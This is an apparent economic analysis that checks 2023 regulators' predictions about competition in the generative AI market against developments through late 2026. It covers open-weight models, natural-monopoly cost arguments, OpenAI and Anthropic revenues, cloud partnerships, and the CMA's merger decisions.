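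The CMA's doubt about funding proved wrong, at least up to December 2026. Developers of open models got the money, and at the costs Epoch AI estimates for models like Kimi K2.5, followers needed far less of it than leaders did. But nearly all of it came from companies that expected to earn it back from something else, or from investors who expected the developer to start charging. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If leading open models become much more expensive to train, as the move to trillions of parameters suggests, companies will find it harder to convince shareholders that they should give the models away.

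### Meta's turn and OpenAI's open model

Meta is the best test of "open first, closed later", because so much early work on open models started from its LLaMA. The original model's licence allowed only research use. Llama 2, released in July 2023, could be used commercially, except by companies with over 700 million monthly users. Meta followed it with Llama 3 and then Llama 4. Cloutier and colleagues blame Llama 4 for ending the momentum R1 had given open models.

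In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Voss (2026), in *Large Language Models Proved Smaller Can Win*, calls it the company's first fully closed flagship and notes that Meta planned $125–145 billion in capital spending for the year. The two may be connected, since a company that spends that much has a reason to start charging for its models. In July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented an improved version for tasks such as coding and operating a computer.

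Meta then partly returned to open models. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters (*Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) described Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as doubling down on open source. But Glimmer has less than a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark 1.3, in September but would not say whether it would open the weights (*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin, 2026). By December, Amazon had the best American open-weight model.

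Alibaba has also released both open and closed models. It published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from that September, as available only through a paid interface.

The CMA had predicted only that a supplier would use open models to build a network of partners and developers and later move away from openness. That prediction *held*. FTC staff also described how this change would harm competition. The firm would first use openness to attract business, collect steady streams of data and grow, and would then close its system "to lock-in customers and lock-out competition". There is little sign that this happened with Meta, so the fuller claim only *partly held*.

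The mechanism the FTC staff described works badly for downloadable models. When a company runs Llama on its own machines, Meta doesn't receive the users' data and can't take back the copies. Customers who had built products on Llama lost only the prospect of a better free version, and by then they could get one from Chinese companies such as Moonshot or Z.ai. That loss would have mattered much more if Meta had been the only source of good open models, as it nearly was in 2023. The staff's argument therefore depends on how many open suppliers there are, which they did not discuss. The argument would become much stronger if the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights.

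OpenAI moved the other way, though not very far. In 2023 the CMA understood that the company would release an open model for commercial use "in the near future". OpenAI did not do so until 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, and it launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 141, about level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released that January. GPT-5 scored 150, so customers still had good reason to pay for it.

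### Downloads, use and revenue

The CMA's most useful idea about open models was that they might not need to match the best closed ones to compete with them. Many jobs, such as classifying customer reviews, don't need the best model available. FTC staff had set a stricter condition, writing that open models might help newcomers if they could "reach parity". They pointed to image generation, where open models had quickly overtaken the closed ones that inspired them.

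Whether open models succeeded depends on the measure. By 2026, they were technically good enough for much work. Download counts can only rank open models against each other, and by that measure Interconnects finds adoption "brutally concentrated" on a few.

Use of open models is a more informative measure, and it grew quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) quoted Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, as saying that use of open models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket, and said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. Krikorian isn't a neutral observer, since Mozilla has long supported open-source software, but Fireworks' token volume also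 suggests that use grew. By August, open models accounted for more than half of all tokens on at least one gateway.

Open models' share of revenue was far smaller. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Even if that happened, closed models would still receive 72% of the spending if each closed query cost 50 times as much as an open one.

Open models may hold down the prices of closed ones even though customers still spend large sums on closed models. A company that sells a closed model may keep its prices down on simple tasks because customers could switch to an open one, and charge what it likes for work that only its model can do. Interconnects describes the market in much this way, as one in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models cut the cost of a task once they can do it too.

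It's harder to show that open models lowered closed models' prices. Moonshot and OpenAI charged the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol, as one would expect if they were competing for the same customers. But OpenAI also had to compete with Anthropic and Google, and nobody can observe what it would have charged without open models. The CMA's claim *partly held*. Token volumes support it for routine work, but revenue shows that open models only weakly restrained closed ones at the top of the market. The agency was still closer to the truth than the FTC staff, since open models won a lot of business without reaching parity.

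The Google memo's technical forecast *partly held*. Followers kept copying the leaders within months, but the best open models still trailed. Its commercial forecast *failed*. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Customers were willing to pay a great deal for a lead of a few months, as long as the leader kept renewing it.

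The memo was also wrong about which kind of open model would catch up. In early 2023, the excitement was about small models that hobbyists could fine-tune in days, such as the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many. Cheap fine-tuning did let many people adapt models, but open models stayed close to the frontier because a few well-funded companies kept paying for pre-training.

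## Entry, early leads and concentration among model makers

Anthropic's revenue shows how much customers will pay for a lead of a few months. If the same few companies always held that lead, they might eventually be able to charge whatever they liked. The CMA considered several ways this could happen. It warned most strongly that the data and resources of large technology companies "may provide them with an insurmountable advantage over smaller organisations". It also thought early movers might keep their lead, user feedback might help the biggest services improve, and a few general models might come to meet most people's needs.

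The CMA said in its next sentence that the size of the advantage was uncertain. The cost of making a model gave some economists a more definite reason to expect concentration.

### The natural-monopoly argument

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek circulated a paper on this in September 2023, the same month as the CMA's report. GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals at the time, and OpenAI had most of the market. The revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), argued that the rising cost of frontier models was pushing the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could.

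A model maker pays for research and training before it has a single customer, and then pays a little more for each request. If F is the fixed cost, q is the amount of use and c is the running cost per unit, the average cost is

AC = F/q + c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model maker spends $6 billion a year on research and training, that running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and that customers buy 6,000 trillion tokens a year. A single firm serving all of them has an average cost of $2 per million tokens. If three firms split the market equally, each spreads its $6 billion over a third as many tokens, and the average cost rises to $4. Together, the three firms spend $18 billion a year on research and training instead of $6 billion.

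One firm is always cheapest in this model, but that does not mean only one can survive. If customers buy Q units in total at price p, then n equal firms can cover their costs as long as

n ≤ (p − c) × Q / F

The table applies this to three invented cases, all with a price of $4 and a running cost of $1.

| Case | Fixed cost per firm | Tokens sold a year | Average cost, one firm | Average cost, three firms | Firms that can survive |
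|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6 billion | 6,000 trillion | $2.00 | $4.00 | 3 |
| Market grows faster than fixed cost | $12 billion | 24,000 trillion | $1.50 | $2.50 | 6 |
| Fixed cost grows faster than market | $30 billion | 12,000 trillion | $3.50 | $8.50 | 1 |

Korinek and Vipra saw that the result depended on whether investment or the market grew faster. They expected both to grow but thought it unclear which would outpace the other.

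So far the market has grown faster than the cost of training. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. Their revenue has therefore grown at least 40-fold since the end of 2023, while the record cost of a training run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4. The gap is smaller on a broader measure of cost. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, ten times what it spent on research and training compute in 2024, although the 2026 figure also covers serving customers. The two companies' revenue grew at least 14-fold between the end of 2024 and August 2026.

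In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) similarly compare a speculative $1 billion cost for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025, and conclude that fixed costs are not high enough to keep rivals out. This comparison understates the barrier, because final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024, and a company that gave up the rest of that research would soon fall behind. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money, but attribute the losses largely to research and growth. Research is one of the fixed costs in the formula, so those losses count against their argument.

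Goldstein and Salib are more convincing on how quickly the investment loses its value. A nineteenth-century railway company could use its track for decades. They ask what would have happened if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, which is roughly how fast the cost of training a model of a given quality has been falling. After three years, a competitor could have built the same line for about 4% of the original price. The leader in AI has to keep paying for new models, and each time a rival with enough money can try to make a better one.

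Limited capacity also leaves room for rivals. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once it is running at full capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could. A model maker needs more chips to serve more customers, so in a shortage it may have to turn business away.

Competition can still be too intense to last. If the products were identical, competition would push the price down to the $1 running cost, and no company would recover its training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this. They also pointed out that many online platforms competed intensely and lost heavily for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The presence of several strong competitors in 2026 therefore does not rule out a monopoly later.

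The prediction that rising fixed costs would produce a monopoly cannot be scored, because it applied only if those costs outgrew the market, and by the end of 2026 they had not.

### A new leader by revenue

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite. Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30%, bringing the total for products using OpenAI's models to 69%. Google had 7%.

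Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). The table shows annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | $9 billion |
| Summer 2026 | Over $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
| Autumn 2026 | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |

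*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the gap is approximate, but Anthropic would still be ahead unless accounting differences made up over 40% of its figure.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November, its annualised revenue was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Revenue had grown by nearly 50% in the previous quarter, so one disappointing model was apparently enough to halt the growth of a company with hundreds of millions of users.

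OpenAI probably still had more users than Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib cite over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Google is harder to compare because it uses its models in search, office software and cloud services, and much of its model revenue is mixed in with revenue from those products.

The leading companies' models were very close in capability. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in late November that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, and described the frontier as "a two-horse race". That description leaves out Google, which also had one of the strongest models.

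Three start-ups that were competing in 2023, Adept, Inflection and Character.ai, lost their independence in practice in 2024 through deals with large technology companies. The CMA had named Adept as an example of a smaller company that had raised enough money to develop models. Korinek and Vipra think the growing investment needed to keep competing played an important role in all three cases.

New companies still entered the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third on a popular leaderboard. Investors were also willing to back founders with relevant experience. By 2025, two former OpenAI executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, were reportedly raising money for their respective start-ups at valuations in the tens of billions of dollars.

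The claim that large technology companies would have an insurmountable advantage was wrong. The two companies with the most revenue from selling models were both independent start-ups in 2023. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had far more money and data, but none of them had the best model in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on large technology companies for investment and computing power, but those companies were funding their own competitors, which is hard to reconcile with an insurmountable advantage.

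The claim would have held up better if it had said only that small organisations face a very serious disadvantage. Adept and Inflection raised a lot of money by ordinary standards and still could not keep up, while Anthropic overcame the disadvantage by becoming very large.

### What falling prices can show

*Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for the technology trade body CCIA, gives the most favourable recent account of competition. It covers the period up to October 2026 and recommends vigilance rather than "broad, pre-emptive regulatory intervention", a position one would expect technology companies to favour.

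Prices have fallen. In its announcement of the study, the CCIA cites a drop of more than 280-fold in two years for performance at the level of GPT-3.5. For GPT-4's level, it gives a fall from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.40 at the end of 2025. The starting date is odd, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, but other figures also show declines. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% within 20 months of that release. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens when it came out in August 2025, an eighth of the $10 that Goldstein and Salib give for the earlier o3.

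These figures are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs were falling too. Chips improved, and developers learned to get the same performance from smaller models. Even a monopolist usually passes on some of its cost savings, since a lower price brings in more customers.

Profits are a better guide, because a company with no serious rivals should be able to keep its prices well above its costs. Anthropic made only a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. With revenue of about $10 billion, OpenAI spent well over two dollars for every dollar it took in. Some of that spending was investment in future models, and companies sometimes accept losses in the hope of dominating later. Still, neither company was earning monopoly profits in 2026.

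The CCIA also highlights a well-known coding leaderboard on which the top position changed hands 13 times in 22 months. That is once every seven weeks or so, but a change at the top can mean very little to customers. On the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used, people compare two answers without any fixed marking scheme, and the probability that they prefer model A to model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

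where Δ is A's lead in points. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points in November 2024, so users would have preferred its answer about 55% of the time. If Google had overtaken OpenAI by the same margin, the leader would have changed, but most users would have struggled to notice. Such close scores are good evidence that customers had alternatives. The number of times the leader changed adds little to that.

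### The gateway figure

In the CCIA's most dramatic example, the three largest American model developers' combined share of use on one major gateway fell from about 72% in June 2025 to 29% in June 2026. A gateway is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models.

The gateway figures, which show the leaders losing most of their share, do not seem to describe the whole market. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing faster than almost any company of their size ever had. Anthropic more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first quarter of 2026, in the middle of the decline shown in the gateway figures.

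Gateway customers are unusual because the main reason to use a gateway is to switch easily. The figures leave out people who pay for ChatGPT and companies that sign contracts directly with Anthropic. Share of use also differs from share of spending. Suppose the gateway measures use in tokens and the three leaders charge eight times as much per token as everyone else, which is about the difference between closed and open models on OpenRouter. The leaders' share of spending would then have fallen from 95% to 77%, a real loss that would still leave them with most of the money.

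The gateway figure suggests what customers do when switching takes almost no effort. Many moved routine work to cheaper models, which fits the growing use of open-weight models.

### Customers with several suppliers

Economists call using several competing suppliers at once "multihoming". It makes a market harder for one supplier to dominate, because a customer who already has accounts with two model makers can move work from one to the other without starting again. The CCIA reports that 78% of companies use at least two model families and 59% use at least three.

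*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same result from a May 2025 survey of the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital business. The survey received 323 usable responses. Of the 281 people who answered the question about models, 80.4% said their organisations used more than one, and 38.4% said they used at least four. Using more than one model was most common in technology (91.2%) and least common in manufacturing (68.8%).

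Only 0.5% of the people contacted for the survey took part, and those who did had already signed up for news about digital business. About a fifth worked in technology and another fifth in education. People who like to experiment with AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true share of businesses that use several models may be well below 80%. The survey also did not measure how much respondents spent on each model, so a company that spends nearly all its AI budget with Anthropic but keeps a few ChatGPT subscriptions counts as multihoming.

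Three of the paper's four authors work for the consultancy Charles River Associates and had advised Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI and its hiring of Inflection's staff. Microsoft had a clear interest in the conclusion that the market was open. The fourth, Chiara Farronato, joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the team had collected its data. The authors disclose all of this on the first page.

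Asoni and colleagues make an economic argument that can be judged separately from the survey. They identify three features that helped a few companies dominate search and social media: network effects, data feedback loops and a price of zero. A rival to Google Search could not attract users by charging less, because Google Search was already free. AI is different because every answer uses computing power, and most makers charge for their better models. A newcomer can therefore offer a slightly worse model at a much lower price, as many Chinese developers have done. Asoni and colleagues warn that this could change if AI services start to connect users with one another or depend more on data that only one company has.

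### Early starts and user data

The CMA expected early movers to benefit from cheaper inputs, a familiar brand, loyal customers, more time to improve their models and a large network of developers. It also said an early lead might not last, because followers could learn from the leader's mistakes and early investments could become obsolete.

OpenAI's brand has proved durable. ChatGPT still had hundreds of millions of weekly users more than three years after its launch. In the survey by Asoni and colleagues, more than half of the organisations that used only one AI system used ChatGPT. OpenAI also collected much of its early training data before publishers began to charge for it.

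OpenAI's other advantages were weaker. Computing power became much cheaper, so companies that trained their models later got more for their money. Business customers moved to Anthropic in large numbers when they preferred its models. Of the four companies that the CMA listed as following OpenAI in releasing foundation models (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia), only Google was among the leaders at the end of 2026. Google had been the obvious favourite before OpenAI. Its researchers published the transformer, the design on which nearly all modern language models rely, in 2017, but the company still fell behind.

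The claim about first movers *partly held*. OpenAI remained among the leaders and stayed popular with the public, but it lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic, which was founded only in 2021.

User data made less difference than FTC staff had feared when they warned of a feedback loop. The CMA had been more doubtful about such loops. One stakeholder told it that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends, so new users do not immediately improve it for others. The CMA thought feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, might still help a company train its next model.

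Extra data helps a company with little data much more than one with a lot. Suppose a model maker uses ratings to estimate what its users want, and its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. Collecting another 10 million ratings would then reduce the error by 29% for a company that has 10 million, but by less than 5% for one that has 100 million. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a feedback loop can favour the company that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

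Goldstein and Salib add that user data became less important when developers turned to reinforcement learning. A company needs good engineers to build the practice tasks for this kind of training, and having many chat users does little to make up for a lack of such engineers.

OpenAI had the most popular chatbot throughout this period but could not stay ahead, so the FTC staff's claim about feedback failed for general-purpose models. The claim might hold up better in programming, because when someone uses an AI system to fix software, tests often show whether the fix worked, which is much more informative than a thumbs-up. Anthropic's success with Claude Code could therefore give it useful data that its rivals lack, but there is no public evidence of how much this has helped.

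### "Hopeless" to compete

Some people at the leading companies made much bolder claims than the regulators did in 2023. At an event in India that June, an investor asked Sam Altman whether a small team with about $10 million could build something substantial. Altman said it was "hopeless" to compete with OpenAI in training foundation models, but that it was their job to try anyway.

The claim mostly held as an answer to that question, since even DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered only the final training run for V3. It failed as a general claim about competing with OpenAI, which Anthropic overtook in revenue within three years.

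Anthropic had made a similar prediction a few months earlier, in a document for investors that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it gave investors a reason to put in money immediately.

Anthropic's claim, unlike most of the regulators', has dates, but it cannot be scored yet because the later generations of models do not exist. The early signs are mixed. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026, and OpenAI was level with Anthropic on at least one index. But the leading companies were improving faster than before, and they had begun to use their own models to do it.

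### Models that help build their successors

In a single paragraph near the end of its discussion of large companies, the CMA said it had heard "some speculative views" that models could help teams build the next ones, particularly by writing code. It was uncertain how far models might go towards improving themselves.

Korinek and Vipra took the idea more seriously and called it an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with a better model than its rivals can develop the next one faster, which extends its lead and speeds up its work again. Unless further progress becomes too difficult, one company could get far enough ahead to dominate the market. When they wrote, in late 2024, Google had recently announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code.

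Two years later, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet DeepMind reported in October that this had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal measure of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually good results of one recent model to more computing power and organisational changes.

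Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true, since AI could be contributing a lot but only just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. But DeepMind's October account is more specific and based on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

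The CMA's "speculative" idea proved correct about usefulness, as models became routine tools for model developers. The CMA could easily have left the idea out, and it was right to include it.

This loop produces a monopoly only if one company has much better tools than the others. If a company is three months ahead and its better tools let it work 25% faster than its nearest rival, it does 15 months' worth of the rival's work in a year, so its lead grows from three months to six. If both companies have equally good tools, both speed up and the lead stays at three months.

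Selling a model reduces this advantage, because competitors' engineers may be able to use it too. The advantage therefore depends mostly on how much better a company's unreleased models are than the ones its rivals have. In November 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a pre-training loss that Parekh puts at about 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the company's best public model. Other leading laboratories also keep stronger models to themselves, and outsiders cannot tell which company is furthest ahead. The claim about a lasting advantage *cannot be scored*, but the tie between the best public models is some evidence against one company already pulling far ahead of the rest.

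### Few leaders, and none of them safe

The CMA's last claim about market structure was that the number of models might shrink if the most powerful ones became good at a wide range of tasks with little customisation. It worried that developers would then have less reason to innovate. Other stakeholders had told the agency to expect many organisations to produce specialised models instead.

The claim *partly held*. General models did become good at a very wide range of tasks, and a few of them brought in most of the revenue. But innovation did not slow down, and the number of models did not shrink. According to the CCIA, 28 companies released more than 90 models in 2025.

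Calling this market concentrated is reasonable. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only sellers, their third-quarter revenue would give a score of about 5,300 on the share index, where a monopoly scores 10,000. The true score is lower because Google and many smaller companies also sell models. But the index would give the same result if OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places every year, and customers are much better off when the leader can lose its position.

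The leading model makers have competed hard with one another, but this gives little reason to think that a company founded in 2026 could join them. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the companies that have had a plausible claim to the world's best model in recent years. All four already existed when the CMA published its report in September 2023.

The amount of money involved makes entering the market harder every year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and lease agreements, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About half of that falls due by the end of 2030. A newcomer would need investors willing to make commitments on a similar scale before it had any customers.

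Those commitments are a danger to Anthropic as well, because it will owe much of the money whether or not customers keep buying. The company warned in the same filing that its growth might slow, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI's flat autumn shows that growth can stop suddenly. If Anthropic's growth stopped for long, the market could lose one of its leaders even if no rival had behaved unfairly.

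## Partnerships, takeovers and bundling by large technology firms

Regulators in 2023 worried most about unfair behaviour by firms that were already powerful. FTC staff warned of exclusive cloud partnerships, purchases of young rivals and bundling. The CMA raised similar possibilities. In July 2024 Vestager and colleagues added that major firms could use partnerships and investments to "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

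Each of these warnings contains two claims, one about what firms would do and one about the damage this would cause. The two need separate evidence, because a company can build a chatbot into its office software without hurting any rival.

| Claim | Conduct to look for | Harm to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firms favour their AI partners | Exclusive terms, or chips and discounts that others can't get | Model makers that lost access to compute as a result |
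| Large firms buy young rivals | Takeovers, or deals with the same effect | Less choice or higher prices afterwards |
| Large firms bundle AI with older products | Assistants built into search, phones, messaging and office software | Rivals that lose customers for reasons other than quality or price |

Most of the conduct happened. There is much less evidence of harm, partly because few authorities got as far as looking for it.

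### How a cloud partnership works

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed public account of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies to hand over information, including internal documents. The staff blacked out many contract terms and often did not say which company a term applied to. They did not determine whether the deals were legal or had harmed competition.

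A partnership starts with an investment, which gives the investor shares or a claim on future profits. By January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights, and Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were reportedly capped at $92 billion.

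The model maker then promises to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years in return for a first investment of up to $4 billion. It committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested.

The model maker gets chips, often at a large discount, along with help from the cloud provider's engineers and access to the provider's business customers. In return for its investment, the cloud provider gets a share of the model maker's revenue and the right to offer its models to cloud customers. In at least one partnership, the model maker could not offer a newer or better model through its own paid interface than through its partner's cloud.

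Some investors also obtained influence and information. At least one had a right to advance notice of important decisions, and one saw weekly revenue trends. An investor with such access can learn a great deal about a company it also competes with. Another investor described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one planned, with its partner's permission, to train its own models on the partner's output, a practice known as distillation.

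### Money that comes back

FTC staff called the return of investment money to the investor's cloud "circular spending". If I is the investment, s is the share of it that comes back as cloud spending, and m is the cloud provider's profit margin on that spending, the net cost of the investment is

net cost = I × (1 − s × m)

In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider invests $1 billion in an AI company, which spends $800 million of it on the provider's cloud services. At a 40% margin, the provider earns $320 million on those sales, which reduces the net cost of its investment to $680 million. It still owns $1 billion worth of shares and can report $800 million in cloud revenue funded by its own investment.

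The provider saves money this way only if it had spare capacity. In a shortage, it could have sold the same chips to another customer at the same margin, so it gains nothing by selling them to a company it has funded.

One provider reasoned in internal documents that it had little to lose, because it could resell the equipment or use it in-house if its partner ran out of money. That makes sense if one model maker fails, but the reasoning would be much weaker if demand for AI fell everywhere at once, because the shares and the equipment would lose value together.

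Later purchase commitments were far larger than the investments that came with them. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. Even if Anthropic received both investments in full and spent them there, it would need another $15 billion, mainly from customers or new investors. Calling the whole deal "circular" is therefore misleading, though the term fits part of it.

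Nvidia has also financed specialist cloud companies that buy its chips. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that this financing might expose Nvidia to an antitrust suit. A cloud company that relies on Nvidia for both money and chips might hesitate to buy from AMD, even if no contract forbids it. The financing also makes Nvidia's sales a less reliable measure of independent demand.

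### The end of exclusivity

Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and in 2020 it announced a supercomputer it had built only for OpenAI. The arrangement began to loosen in January 2025, within days of the FTC staff's report, when Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity in place of full exclusivity.

Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The agreement kept OpenAI's paid interface exclusive to Microsoft's cloud until the two companies dropped that restriction in April 2026. Both Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic by the end of 2023, so it was not tied to a single cloud investor.

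Regulators probably had little to do with the end of Microsoft's exclusive deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, the best-known deal of its kind. OpenAI needed more than Microsoft was supplying, and by October 2024 its leaders were reportedly complaining that Microsoft was too slow to provide servers. Microsoft had told investors that July that it was short of AI capacity. The shortage was expected to give cloud providers power over model makers, but it helped to end this deal.

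Antitrust scrutiny had one visible effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 to stave off that scrutiny, according to Reuters. But it kept its financial stake and continued to receive information from OpenAI.

The internal documents contain some evidence that smaller developers suffered. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding.

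These documents show that small customers went without chips, but not that a provider turned them away to protect its partner. Any seller with too few chips might prefer a large customer on a long contract. FTC staff did not know whether the provider's ability to supply start-ups had changed since 2023.

The 2023 prediction that cloud firms would use partnerships to favour themselves and their partners over newcomers *partly held*. Partners did get better terms, but nobody has shown that the partnerships kept others out. The prediction was fairly easy to make, because Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI was already public when the staff wrote it.

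### Did the partnerships fund challengers or capture them?

Supporters of the partnerships can argue that without them, Google might have faced no independent rival at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars before they had much revenue, and FTC staff acknowledged that the cloud providers were by far their largest source of funding and computing resources.

Critics can point to what the model makers gave up. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work. That would give Microsoft a strong position in any negotiation. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also seems to have limited its choices. OpenAI's plan to buy the programming start-up Windsurf for about $3 billion collapsed in July 2025, reportedly in part because OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get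 Windsurf's technology. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license that technology and hire Windsurf's chief executive.

Each reading is right about a different period. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft at first, but it could bargain once it had hundreds of millions of users and other cloud providers wanted its business. Anthropic could use the rivalry between two investors to bargain from early on. The partnerships would probably have looked much worse if the two companies' products had failed, since an investor with access to a partner's technology and engineers is well placed to absorb what remains of the partner.

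The warning that partnerships could co-opt competitive threats did not come true for OpenAI and Anthropic, at least up to December 2026. Both compete directly with their investors and sell through several clouds. They have become harder for any one provider to control, but they still depend on large technology companies as a group and owe more money to all of them.

### Deals that merger law struggled to reach

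The CMA examined five arrangements between large technology companies and model makers. Under UK law, it must first establish that a merger has taken place. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over another company's policy, which a company can have without owning a majority of the shares. A move from material influence to actual control counts as a new merger. The target's UK turnover or the two companies' combined share of UK supply must also be large enough.

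| Deal | CMA decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Outside merger rules, May 2024 | A small investment gave Microsoft no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | It was a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger rules, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Outside merger rules, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
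| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger rules, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not gained control |

The CMA assessed the effect on competition in only one of the five cases. The other four decisions therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the partnerships were harmless, though they are sometimes cited as showing that they were. When the CMA closed the OpenAI case, nearly 15 months after first asking for comments, it warned against reading the decision as a finding that the partnership raised no concerns.

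Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection was the first prominent example of a large firm hiring a start-up's founders and much of its staff, and paying to license its technology, without buying the company. The licence fee can repay the start-up's investors, and the start-up continues to exist, though with few of the people who made it valuable. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June, and Google made one with Character.ai in August for a reported $2.7 billion. According to FTC staff, the former heads of all three start-ups took senior jobs at the firms that hired them.

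Lawyers may have chosen this structure partly to avoid merger review, but it does not always work. The CMA decided that Inflection's team and know-how together amounted to a business, so hiring the team and licensing the know-how could be a merger. Germany's competition authority also regarded the deal as a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

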